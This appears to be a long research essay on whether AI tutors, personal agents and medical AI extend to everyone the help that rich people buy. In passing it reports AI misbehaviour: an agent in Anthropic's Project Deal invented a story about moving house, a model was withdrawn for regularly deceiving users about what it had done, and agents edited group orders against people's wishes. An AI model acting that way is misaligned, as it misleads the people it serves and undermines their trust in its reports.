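Chatbots will do a pupil's homework on request, which human tutors are not supposed to do. To measure the effect on learning, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial in a Turkish high school with about 1,000 pupils. During four 90-minute maths sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, and the version with hints raised them by 127 percent. On an exam they then took without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the version with hints scored about the same.

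Later evidence suggests that an AI tutor can sometimes help students learn by giving them answers. Walker and colleagues include a study of American college students who learned more when the AI gave the answer and an explanation immediately than when it began with encouragement and hints. Pupils can learn from the explanation if they read it, but those who only want to finish will copy the answer.

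In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, with no AI allowed in either test. Chat logs showed that 61 percent of AI users mainly had it explain things, 9 percent mainly had it write for them, and 27 percent did both. The students who mainly had it write handed in better essays that day but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. There were very few of these students, and because they chose how to use the AI, they may have differed in other ways from those who mainly had it explain things.

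These students knew a test was coming and had proctors in the room. Ordinary homework gives pupils more reason to take the shortcut. Another study in the Stanford review analysed 3.2 million interactions on an American maths platform before and after the release of ChatGPT, which students could use even if their school provided no AI. After the release, older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot. In supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about a quarter relative to problems built around graphs, which are harder to paste.

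The losses in Maryland are harder to explain. Students with the AI assistant took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. About 74 percent of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11 percent were for practice or help preparing for tests. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college. But final grades are not a common exam, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few harsh markers could shift the average. The estimate for all courses was also not statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence that participation fell is stronger, because the drop was large and appeared in both samples that Liu and colleagues analysed.

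*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a larger trial covering 7,200 students over three semesters, found the opposite. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tool they thought would best help their students, and scores rose in supervised, in-person exams. Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they chose the course materials and whether the assistant taught directly or asked questions, so involving the teacher isn't enough. It may matter that an instructor starts from a particular problem in the course rather than a tool the university has already built.

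### Pupils who don't ask

In the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low could see every message that pupils in the second year sent. Of these pupils, 96 percent tried the tutor at least once. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and asked for its help 17 percent of the time when an exercise went wrong. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to the tutor's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk". In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but the share of sessions in which pupils wrote to it did not noticeably change.

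These pupils at least had a teacher and a fixed time to practise. Carly Robinson and colleagues at Stanford studied an AI reading tutor in two American districts that serve many poor families. The provider said children needed at least 30 minutes a week to benefit. According to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), children working alone averaged about two minutes a week in an after-school programme and just over five in class. Those with a person beside them encouraging them averaged three minutes after school and almost ten in class. Many children never logged on. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tutor worked, because so few pupils used it enough.

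A maths tutor called Goblins did better in Arizona, where pupils could talk to a cartoon of their own teacher. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, but only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week. That is close to what education researchers call the five-percent problem, in which only about one pupil in twenty uses learning software as much as its makers recommend.

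The exception is Sierra Leone, where 69 percent of the pupils in the Gemini classes completed at least the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. The software was an ordinary Google product, and some of these pupils had trouble reading. Here, though, the lesson was built around using it. The teacher set the task, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, so a pupil who came to class took part. Teachers supplied the attendance and attention that Kraft says AI cannot.

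Whether stronger or richer pupils use AI tutors more depends on who controls their use. Where use was largely up to the child, as with the reading tutor, the children who logged on were more often those already doing well. Oreopoulos and Low cite research showing that better-off families are more likely to take up optional educational resources. But Maryland students with the best high-school grades generally used the assistant less than those with the worst, and Goblins reached many pupils who were still learning English. Greater use does not help weaker students if they mainly use the tools to avoid studying.

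Equal use can also widen the gap between stronger and weaker pupils. In Sierra Leone, the estimates imply that a pupil who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who began one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06. The Nigerian programme also helped stronger pupils more. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI is widening or narrowing educational inequality generally, and almost nothing on whether gains last beyond a few weeks.

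### Software with expensive adults

Some rich families have started to pay for AI teaching, but it comes with human staff. The best-known example is Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Austin, Texas. Its pupils spend about two hours each morning learning the core subjects from software that adjusts to their level, and the rest of the day on projects and practical skills. In 2025 it charged about $40,000 a year in Austin and $75,000 in San Francisco. By comparison, Khanmigo and its exercises cost about $15 per pupil a year in Tennessee.

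Most of the difference pays for things other than software. Alpha employs well-paid adults, whom it calls guides, to set goals, keep pupils working and reward them when they succeed. The school says it keeps chatbots out of the core lessons because pupils use them to cheat. It also says its pupils learn twice as fast as others, but it bases this on its own test scores rather than a randomised trial, and children whose parents pay such fees would probably do well in many schools. The design is still interesting because a school with plenty of money chose to leave the explaining to software and spend heavily on adults who make sure that pupils use it.

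Large public school systems, by contrast, have been restricting AI. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for pupils of all ages. An official in one American district told LA School Report that extra help for struggling pupils "has to come from a human teacher". At least during school hours, this is the opposite of the feared outcome, in which poor children get screens instead of the human attention that rich children receive.

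Given the results in Turkey, caution makes sense for younger children. But a school can't control what pupils do at home, where they are most likely to have a chatbot write their essays. A ban in schools removes the supervised use that has worked best in trials but leaves much of the harmful use in place. Private schools can keep using AI, so if good ways of teaching with it emerge over the next few years, richer pupils may benefit from them first after all.

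### How far the tutor has spread

In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, cited in the SCALE Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54 percent of US middle and high school students said they used AI for school. Far fewer have anything like regular AI tutoring, since the question also covers students who have asked a chatbot for an essay only once.

Whether rich families got tutors first, and how long everyone else waited, depends on whether we count from human tutors or AI tutors. Rich families had human tutors centuries ago, so a tutor for everyone would arrive far later than any of Varian's timetables. AI tutors had almost no luxury stage. Pupils in Ghana were learning maths from an AI tutor within about a year of Khanmigo's launch in 2023, which nobody could have predicted from what rich children had.

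An AI tutor can match a human tutor for a single session with a willing learner, but it has not done so over a school year, mainly because most pupils rarely ask it for help. Yet the gap between AI programmes and the human tutoring that schools could provide on a large scale may be small. The Khanmigo programme's effect of 0.06 to 0.14 is not far from the 0.13 that human tutors average with pupils in grades 6 to 11, and intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars a year. The programme's $15 price leaves out the teachers who ran the sessions, whom the schools were already paying. For that price, pupils probably got good exercises and a set time to do them, more than they got a tutor.

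Most of these trials used models that are one or more generations old. Newer models explain better and make fewer mistakes, but poor explanations did not hold pupils back in Tennessee. Results could change more if AI tutors were able to start conversations, speak aloud, remember pupils from week to week and alert a parent or teacher when work is missing.

There is about a 90 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, more than 80 percent of American middle and high school students will say in a survey like RAND's that they use AI for school. A second forecast covers randomised trials that report by then, last at least a school year, include at least 1,000 pupils and leave it to pupils to ask the AI for help. There is about a 75 percent chance that the AI tutors in those trials will raise standardised test scores by an average of less than 0.15 standard deviations, compared with the same lessons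 without AI.

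## AI assistants: what they do, whom they serve and who pays

AI tutors often fail because pupils don't ask them for help. In autumn 2026 several companies launched personal assistants that are supposed to act before their users ask. Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, and OpenAI released Dots three weeks later. In October Anthropic previewed Claude Duet for paying American subscribers who joined a waiting list, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

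All three are agents of the kind that Gates predicted in 2023. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Muse can read its user's email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and pay by card, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example well beyond what Google Now could do, in which a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

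### How well agents do each part of the job

A human assistant plans, knows the employer's affairs, acts with the employer's authority, deals with other people, runs physical errands and keeps secrets. Two recent evaluations cover much of this list.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 short tasks, such as finding a backpack under $75 or choosing studio flats to rent. The researchers decided in advance what a satisfactory result must include, but not what the answer should be. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 tasks. Across all 23 agents, 32 percent of attempts passed. Even the best agents lost most of their points on research, often because they claimed more than the web page they cited supported.

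*VibeLifeBench* (2026), by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, tests AI agents on responsibilities that typically last about a month. In one of its 200 simulated tasks, the agent organises a trip to Japan with the user's parents. Nobody tells it that the mother's passport expires too soon or that the diabetic father needs a doctor's letter for his insulin. Flight times change without notice, and a scammer sends a fake demand for a visa fee. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, scored 32.5 out of 100.

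| Part of the job | What VibeLifeBench checked | Checks Claude Opus 5 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the employer's affairs | Keeping lasting records of plans and commitments | 28% |
| Planning | Changing the plan when something else changes | 32% |
| Taking the initiative | Acting or warning the user without a prompt | 34% |
| Acting with authority | Doing only what the user has authorised | 35% |
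| Discretion | Protecting private data and avoiding unsafe actions | 31% |

These figures are approximate, because the researchers sorted the checks by keyword. They probably also understate agents' abilities, because some checks require a record in a very specific form and stronger models have come out since. VibeLifeBench has no scores from human assistants, who would surely miss some of the traps too. But Claude Opus 5's pass rate fell from 52 percent of the checks in the first third of a task to 38 percent in the last third, whereas a human assistant usually gets better at the job with time.

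Agents already do well at finding things in their users' files. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test by the journalist Casey Newton, whose dot agent turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule. It also helped fill in an insurance form by finding his lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Understanding what a particular person wants is harder. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents scored lower on professional tasks when simulated users of various kinds made the requests than when the requests kept their original wording.

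The best evidence on how AI assistants deal with other people is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained on their behalf for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard he already owned, and another agent invented a story about moving house. The agents dealt only with each other, so the experiment didn't test whether a restaurant manager would do an agent the favour he might do a secretary he has known for years.

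AI assistants remain weakest at physical errands. An agent can order groceries, but a person still has to deliver them. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten leading models at controlling simulated robots through code. The code failed at some point in 65 runs, and the model went on to complete a task in only three of them.

### Supervision and free time

Agents still need supervision, and the companies have built it in. Muse handles low-risk tasks alone but asks before doing anything consequential, and Dots can buy things only with the user's approval.

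Supervising takes time. Suppose that a job takes T minutes by hand, that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes c minutes, and that the agent succeeds with probability p. If the user has to redo every failed job, the average saving is

p × T − c

For a 30-minute job that takes 10 minutes to explain and check, an agent that succeeds 55 percent of the time, like the best in EverydayBench, saves 6.5 minutes. One that succeeds 32 percent of the time, the average for all agents, saves nothing. A human assistant who succeeded 95 percent of the time would save 18.5 minutes. The formula underestimates the time saved when a failed attempt is still partly useful, and overestimates it when the user doesn't notice the failure.

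An agent's success also depends on how much computing it uses. In EverydayBench, GPT-6 Sol passed 23 tasks at its lowest effort setting and 35 at its highest. In the example, the user loses a minute at the low setting and saves nearly four at the high one. If cheap plans provide less computing, their subscribers may get an agent that isn't worth using.

In *Facebook isn't a charity. The poor will pay by surrendering their data*, his 2015 article on Varian's rule, Morozov suggested that the rich hire assistants because they like free time, not because they like assistance. He argued that poorer people might get the gadgets but spend the time they saved on extra work emails, new forms or earning the money for higher insurance bills. By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicts that everyone's agent will "free up time for the things you enjoy" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta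 launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

The best evidence on private life covers chatbots rather than agents. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tracked browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They predicted how useful ChatGPT would be to each household from its browsing before ChatGPT existed, and based their estimates on that prediction instead of simply comparing users with non-users. Adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5, while time spent on productive tasks such as research and job hunting stayed the same. The researchers estimate, using a model of how households divide their time, that adopters became 76 to 176 percent more efficient at the productive tasks.

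That gain is large, but it doesn't directly measure free time. The hours spent on productive tasks did not fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something the data don't cover, perhaps television or time on a phone. People may have got more done in the same number of hours.

Time saved at work differs from time saved at home because an employer can claim it. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that AI let its users spend 1.3 percentage points more of their time at work on leisure, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week. Blank and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others in which workers whose jobs were more exposed to generative AI worked longer hours. Morozov's pessimism therefore looks more justified for paid work than for life at home.

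### Whom the assistant serves

Morozov's main objection was about loyalty. Someone who hires a human assistant pays only a wage and doesn't expect the assistant to copy their letters and sell the contents. A free digital assistant, he argued, exists to collect and sell its users' information. Users lose when they give up their data in return for fairly trivial services, and again when the company uses the data to shape what they see. The company, rather than the user, holds the power that a rich employer has over a servant.

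In 2026 this is partly true of chatbots. OpenAI shows advertisements in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model works out what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. According to *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026), a separate system writes the answers. If the separation holds, advertisers can pay to appear next to the advice but not to change it. Even then, an employer would fire a human assistant who showed the employer's letters to shops so that they could send suitable catalogues.

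Muse has no advertisements, and Meta promises to keep what users tell Muse away from its advertising systems. Meta trains its models on users' conversations unless they opt out. As Constantin points out, the advertising promise is only a policy until Meta releases a confidential version whose contents the company can't see. Meta planned to release it by the end of 2026.

An agent can also fail its user without any commercial motive. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. An employer who caught a human assistant doing this would stop delegating important work to them.

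### Who pays

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, asked in *On AI agents* how digital butlers were supposed to make money. He noted that technologists had promised software agents since the early 1990s, but people instead got feeds and recommendations designed to keep them on a site or sell them things. He called these "digital sales associates". He thought there was little money in a cheap product that served only its user. He predicted that agents would either be a luxury for people who fly business class or depend on reselling personal data, and offered to revisit the question in 2029.

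| December 2026 | Who can have it | Monthly price | Other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Adults in the United States | $0, $20 or $100 | A planned share of each purchase |
| Dots | ChatGPT subscribers worldwide, from the standard plan up | $20 or more | – |
| Claude Duet | Some American subscribers | $20 or more | – |
| ChatGPT without Dots | Anyone online where it is available | $0 or more | Advertising |

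So far the luxury half of Karpf's prediction looks wrong. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, began as a small luxury because individuals could at first get them only on Pro, its premium plan. In *Dots opens up*, Altman told Ortiz (2026) that they needed a lot of computing. Nine weeks later OpenAI said it had made them more efficient and added them to its $20 standard plan, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Altman has said to expect a mass-market product for billions of people "someday".

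Karpf's question about money is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT's advertisements were bringing in $1 billion a year. With over a billion weekly users, that is less than $1 a year per user, compared with $240 from a standard subscription. The advertisements were less than 200 days old and didn't yet run in every country. By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising would still have to grow enormously to pay for an agent that works all day for everyone.

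Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund Muse by taking a share of transactions. A reader who replied to Karpf's essay had predicted this, comparing it to the way delivery apps make money. If Meta's share were 3 percent, a household would have to buy $8,000 worth of goods a year through Muse for Meta to earn $240. That is a tenth of the income of the $80,000 household in the earlier price model and 40 percent of the income of the $20,000 household. If the cost of running the agent fell tenfold, $800 of purchases would be enough. Until costs fall that far, a company funded by commissions has more reason to devote computing to customers who buy a lot.

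Commission also gives the company a reason to encourage spending, because it earns less when its agent finds a cheaper product or talks the user out of a purchase, however useful the advice. Meta could ignore this incentive to protect its reputation, but a salaried human assistant doesn't have it.

### Can competition make agents loyal?

In a talk quoted in *Privacy is sooo… yesterday*, Varian said he expected intense competition, and he was right. Muse, Dots and Duet have rivals in Gemini Spark, OpenClaw and Hermes, which Mithun MK names in *Your AI agent will run your errands*. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the cheaper access to Dots as a move against Meta. A company whose agent cheats its users could lose them to a rival.

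That only works if users notice. In two of the four versions of Project Deal's market, each person's agent was randomly assigned to be either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Haiku got worse deals, but rated them almost exactly as fair as people with Opus rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results from Haiku. If people can't tell a weak agent from a strong one, they are unlikely to spot one that steers them slightly towards certain shops. Reviewers who send the same request to many agents could detect the steering, so competition may depend more on good testing than on individual customers. Switching is also harder once an agent has learned its user's habits.

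A subscription removes much of the conflict, because the company no longer needs advertisers or shops to pay. But if an assistant that serves only its user costs $20 a month and the free one also serves shops, people with more money are more likely to have the one that serves only them, which is close to what Morozov feared.

For more privacy, people can install open-source agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes on their own computers, so that no company has to see their letters. These agents still need a language model. The best downloadable model in VibeLifeBench, GLM-5.2, scored 25.4 points, modestly below Claude Opus 5's 32.5, but it is far too large for an ordinary laptop. People who connect OpenClaw to a company's model instead send their data to that company.

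### When everyone has an agent

Part of an assistant's value is positional, meaning that it depends on who else has one. If every other diner has an agent checking for cancellations at a popular restaurant, the restaurant still has the same number of tables, and the diner without an agent is at a disadvantage, like the one applicant without a tutor.

Agents may also hinder each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each person, that could message each other. The separate agents did worse in all four simulated settings, each of which involved people sharing something scarce. The results for Claude Opus 5 are below, as a percentage of the best possible outcome unless stated otherwise.

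| What people shared | One agent for everyone | An agent each | An agent each, after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64 | 30 | Better than one shared agent in groups of four and eight, with a lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for software changes | 92 | 81 | 97, with a lead agent and a known order of priority |
| A clinic's calendar (percent of urgent patients handled properly) | 84 | 71 | 95, with stricter booking instructions |
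| A group meal order or trip booking | Honoured one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents | – | 73 percent of failed attempts succeeded on a second try, against 46 percent without the fix |

The group orders most closely resemble the tasks Muse and Dots are meant to do. One person might want only a side dish, or need to eat early because of medication. Across four models, that request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. The fix that worked was to block the checkout until the agent had read its messages. Agents also edited the order against somebody's wishes in 65 to 77 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

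Most of these failures look fixable. But the researchers controlled every agent in the experiment. In practice, one friend may use Muse and another Dots, and neither company can assign a leader to the other's agent. The restaurant or booking site is better placed to set the rules, since every agent has to use it.

Similar agents may also all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running OpenAI's Sol model completed an average of 6.0 of eight possible jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent got a different number and fell to 5.1 when all nine got the same one. Human assistants naturally differ from one another, but if most people rely on agents from three or four companies, the agents may all try to book the same restaurant at the same moment.

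Unequal agents could do the most harm in bargaining. In Project Deal, a seller with Opus got an average of $2.68 more for the same item than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each advantage was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

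Other experiments had similar results. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger versions of the Qwen model got better deals as both buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the stronger of two models from the same family gained more in either role, although when the models came from different companies, the more capable one did not always win. The differences within a company's own range are the ones that matter for its customers, because companies usually save their strongest models and most of their computing for expensive plans. A poor family with a free agent could pay slightly more for anything negotiable than it did when every customer saw the same price.

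*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. The basic service seems more practical, since a large shop that can afford a strong agent has little reason to use a weaker one in negotiations. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users. Even a mediocre agent may help a family that now deals with those platforms without any help.

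### How close this is to a personal assistant

Agents that act for their users arrived in late 2026, after both of Varian's 2013 deadlines had passed, and have not yet reached most people. Price is no longer the main reason, since a $20-a-month plan costs a tiny fraction of a human assistant's wage. It takes 0.3 percent of the $80,000 household's income and 1.2 percent of the $20,000 household's.

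Rich people had human assistants long before AI assistants existed, so the service as a whole fits the rule that the rich get things first. The software itself showed little of that order, since Dots moved from the premium plan to the standard one in nine weeks and Muse was free from its first day.

AI agents still aren't equivalent to human assistants. An agent is already a fair substitute for an assistant's time on a single research or shopping task that the user checks, but it can't yet take responsibility for a month of work that nobody checks, which is much of what the rich pay for. The success rates should rise quickly, but better models won't determine whose interests the agent serves.

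There is about an 80 percent chance that by the end of 2027 an agent will pass at least 80 percent of EverydayBench's tasks, up from 55 percent. There is about a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 at least a quarter of American adults will say in a national survey that an AI agent booked, bought or cancelled something for them in the past month.

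## AI medical teams: what better access to doctors and medical AI achieves

Rich people hire private doctors for some of the same reasons they hire assistants, including quick attention and having someone to take responsibility. Forecasts that AI will give everyone a medical team usually assume that private doctors also make the rich healthier. An AI could match these doctors and still save few lives if that assumption is wrong. Even if it is right, it matters whether the benefit comes from a doctor's advice or from the tests, drugs and operations that follow.

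### What a concierge doctor adds

In concierge medicine, patients pay a regular fee for fast, unhurried access to a doctor, usually on top of their insurance. Center for Health Journalism's *Members only* (2018) describes a University of Michigan programme that charged $300 a month for unlimited appointments, shorter waits, access to doctors at any hour and extra tests. The fee would take 0.9 percent of income for the $400,000 household in the earlier price model, 4.5 percent for the $80,000 household and 18 percent for the $20,000 household. More than 300 of the university's faculty signed a letter of protest.

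Even so, the number of American practice sites offering concierge care or a similar fee-based service grew by 83 percent between 2018 and 2023, according to a study by Zhu and colleagues quoted in Healthcare Economist's *The rise of concierge medicine* (2025).

Adam Leive, Guy David and Molly Candon studied older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, whose doctors had switched to concierge practice. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, patients who had enrolled were spending over 25 percent more on health care a year after the switch than a comparison group, and the increase came mainly from healthier patients. The researchers found little evidence that enrolling changed the risk of dying. The extra spending did not include the concierge fee, according to KevinMD (2024), a medical blog. Visits of 25 minutes became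 more common, while shorter and longer ones became rarer.

A few years may be too short for better prevention to save lives, and patients may gain comfort or convenience that doesn't appear in death records. Studies of one large concierge network also found fewer hospital admissions among its members, so the effect on spending may depend on how the doctors practise. But for people who already have insurance, as all of Leive's patients did, faster access to a doctor seems to add little to survival.

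Concierge medicine also can't spread far in its present form. The practices in the study limited each doctor to 600 patients. If an ordinary doctor has 1,800, giving everyone a concierge doctor would take three times as many doctors, and each doctor who switched would leave 1,200 patients needing a new one. Leive told Medical Xpress (2024) that the model could end up "crowding out people who have lower incomes and are sicker". The people who joined had fewer chronic conditions than those who did not, and neighbourhood income influenced the decision to join more than health did.

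### Why the rich live longer

Rich Americans live much longer than poor ones. In *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001-2014*, Chetty, Stepner and colleagues (2016) matched 1.4 billion tax records with death records to estimate life expectancy at age 40. The richest 1 percent of men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 percent, and for women the gap was 10.1 years. The gap also grew between 2001 and 2014, as life expectancy rose by 2.34 years for men in the top 5 percent of incomes and by 0.32 years for men in the bottom 5 percent.

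The gap in life expectancy between rich and poor has many causes besides medical care, so it doesn't measure the value of better doctors. Poorer people smoke more and are more likely to do dangerous work. Illness also makes people poor, because someone with a serious heart condition may have to stop working. When Chetty and colleagues compared parts of the country, the life expectancy of poor people was closely related to smoking and had no clear relation to measures of access to medical care. This comparison can't prove that care is useless, since places with good hospitals differ from others in many ways.

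A large experiment gives a better idea of what basic care achieves. In 2017 the American tax agency wrote to 3.9 million households that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance, but not to others chosen at random. Jacob Goldin and two colleagues found that the letters led more people to get insured, and estimated that they prevented one death over two years for every 1,648 people aged 45 to 64 in the households that were sent one. Only a small share of recipients got coverage because of the letter, so the benefit to those who did must have been large. Insurance gives people access to tests, drugs and operations as well as advice.

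Studies of people with a doctor in the family come closest to testing the effect of advice alone, because a relative can answer questions at any hour and say when a symptom is serious. In Sweden, Yiqun Chen, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova used several methods, including comparing the relatives of people who won and lost lotteries for places at medical school. They found that having a doctor in the family improved people's health and prolonged their lives. They calculated that giving every Swede the same benefit would close 18 percent of the gap in mortality between rich and poor. But a similar study of Dutch lotteries found that having a child who became a doctor made no important difference to parents' mortality.

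These studies suggest that going from no care to ordinary care saves lives, going from ordinary to luxury care saves few, and expert advice may help somewhat. An AI doctor therefore has the most to offer people who have no doctor now. But they are also the people most likely to lack the tests and drugs it recommends.

### The model alone and the person using it

Models have done well on written medical cases for years, but real patients don't come with a written case. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured how much this matters in a trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a terrible headache on a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly gave some of them one of three chatbots and told the rest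 to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than those without. Many left out important details because they didn't know which ones mattered. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but usually alongside others, and participants often failed to pick it out. When two people described a bleed on the brain in similar words, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

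The models were from 2024, and participants were acting out an illness they didn't have, so they might not have tried as hard as people in real pain. But a stronger model would not necessarily have solved the problem, since these models could already give the right answer about 95 percent of the time. The chatbots mostly left participants to decide what to say, where a good doctor would have known what to ask.

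Google researchers tested whether a chatbot prepares patients better for a doctor's visit when it leads the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) covers 802 American adults who used the Google Health app before seeing a doctor. Some talked to a plain chatbot, and others to an agent built on the same model that asked about their condition, told them what to expect and listed questions for the doctor. Among those who answered a survey, about 74 percent of agent users felt prepared for the visit, 17 percentage points more than plain chatbot users. Clinicians who didn't know which was which also preferred the agent.

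However, the clinicians' ratings of a conversation were not significantly related to the patients' ratings. Patients apparently could not tell which advice a doctor would think good, much as the people in Project Deal could not tell that they had the weaker agent. Relying on competition for customers to improve medical chatbots is therefore risky.

### Consultations with real patients

The most direct comparison between an AI and doctors comes from a Boston clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with Google's medical AI, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked questions, revised a list of possible diagnoses as it went, and told the patient what the doctor might want to consider. Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the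 medical records.

AMIE had listed the right diagnosis, or something very close, for 90 percent of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and it put the right one first for 56 percent. Other doctors, who did not know which work was AMIE's, rated its diagnoses and the clinic's about equally good and found no clear difference in the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the clinic's plans as more practical and better value.

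This is close to equivalence for the thinking part of an appointment, but AMIE and the doctors did not work under the same conditions. Many of the clinic's doctors had read AMIE's conversation and list before making their own, so AMIE may have improved their results. On the other hand, only the doctors could examine the patient. The study also left out pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who had only a phone to chat on.

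A doctor watched every conversation live, ready to stop it. No doctor had to, but doctors added a remark in three cases, once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come. This supervision was sensible for a first study, but it meant that each patient took up more of doctors' time than an ordinary appointment would.

Neither Google study measured whether patients got better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Directional AI Advice*, which covered over 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. They randomly offered some patients a free chatbot before the appointment. As with AI tutors, most people who had access did not use it. The 17 percent who did were more often young, male and employed.

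| Share of visits that led to | Without the chatbot | Effect of offering it | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| A diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

Total spending stayed the same. Patients with access to the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the difference was barely significant and could mean they went elsewhere. Doctors found that these patients described their symptoms more clearly but were less inclined to follow instructions. The patients were less satisfied with their appointments.

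Chen and colleagues doubt that the chatbot was simply giving the best medical advice, though fewer antibiotic prescriptions may be an improvement because Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe them. The chatbot attached a warning to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics and recommended tests without reservation 95 percent of the time. A company could be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, but the patient or the hospital pays for an unnecessary test. At the time, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behaviour included the aim of protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A private doctor may also practise defensively, but the patient at least pays the doctor's fee.

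Chen and colleagues also looked for benefits to patients who had no chatbot, since doctors might have changed how they treated everyone. They found none. If that holds elsewhere, people who don't use medical AI will not benefit from other people's use of it.

### Helping the clinician instead

An AI can check the work of whoever is treating the patient, instead of advising the patient directly. This avoids many of the problems in the Oxford trial, because a trained person examines the patient and decides what to write down. Such checks could matter most in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD.

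Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of medical training. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red mark before going on. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home.

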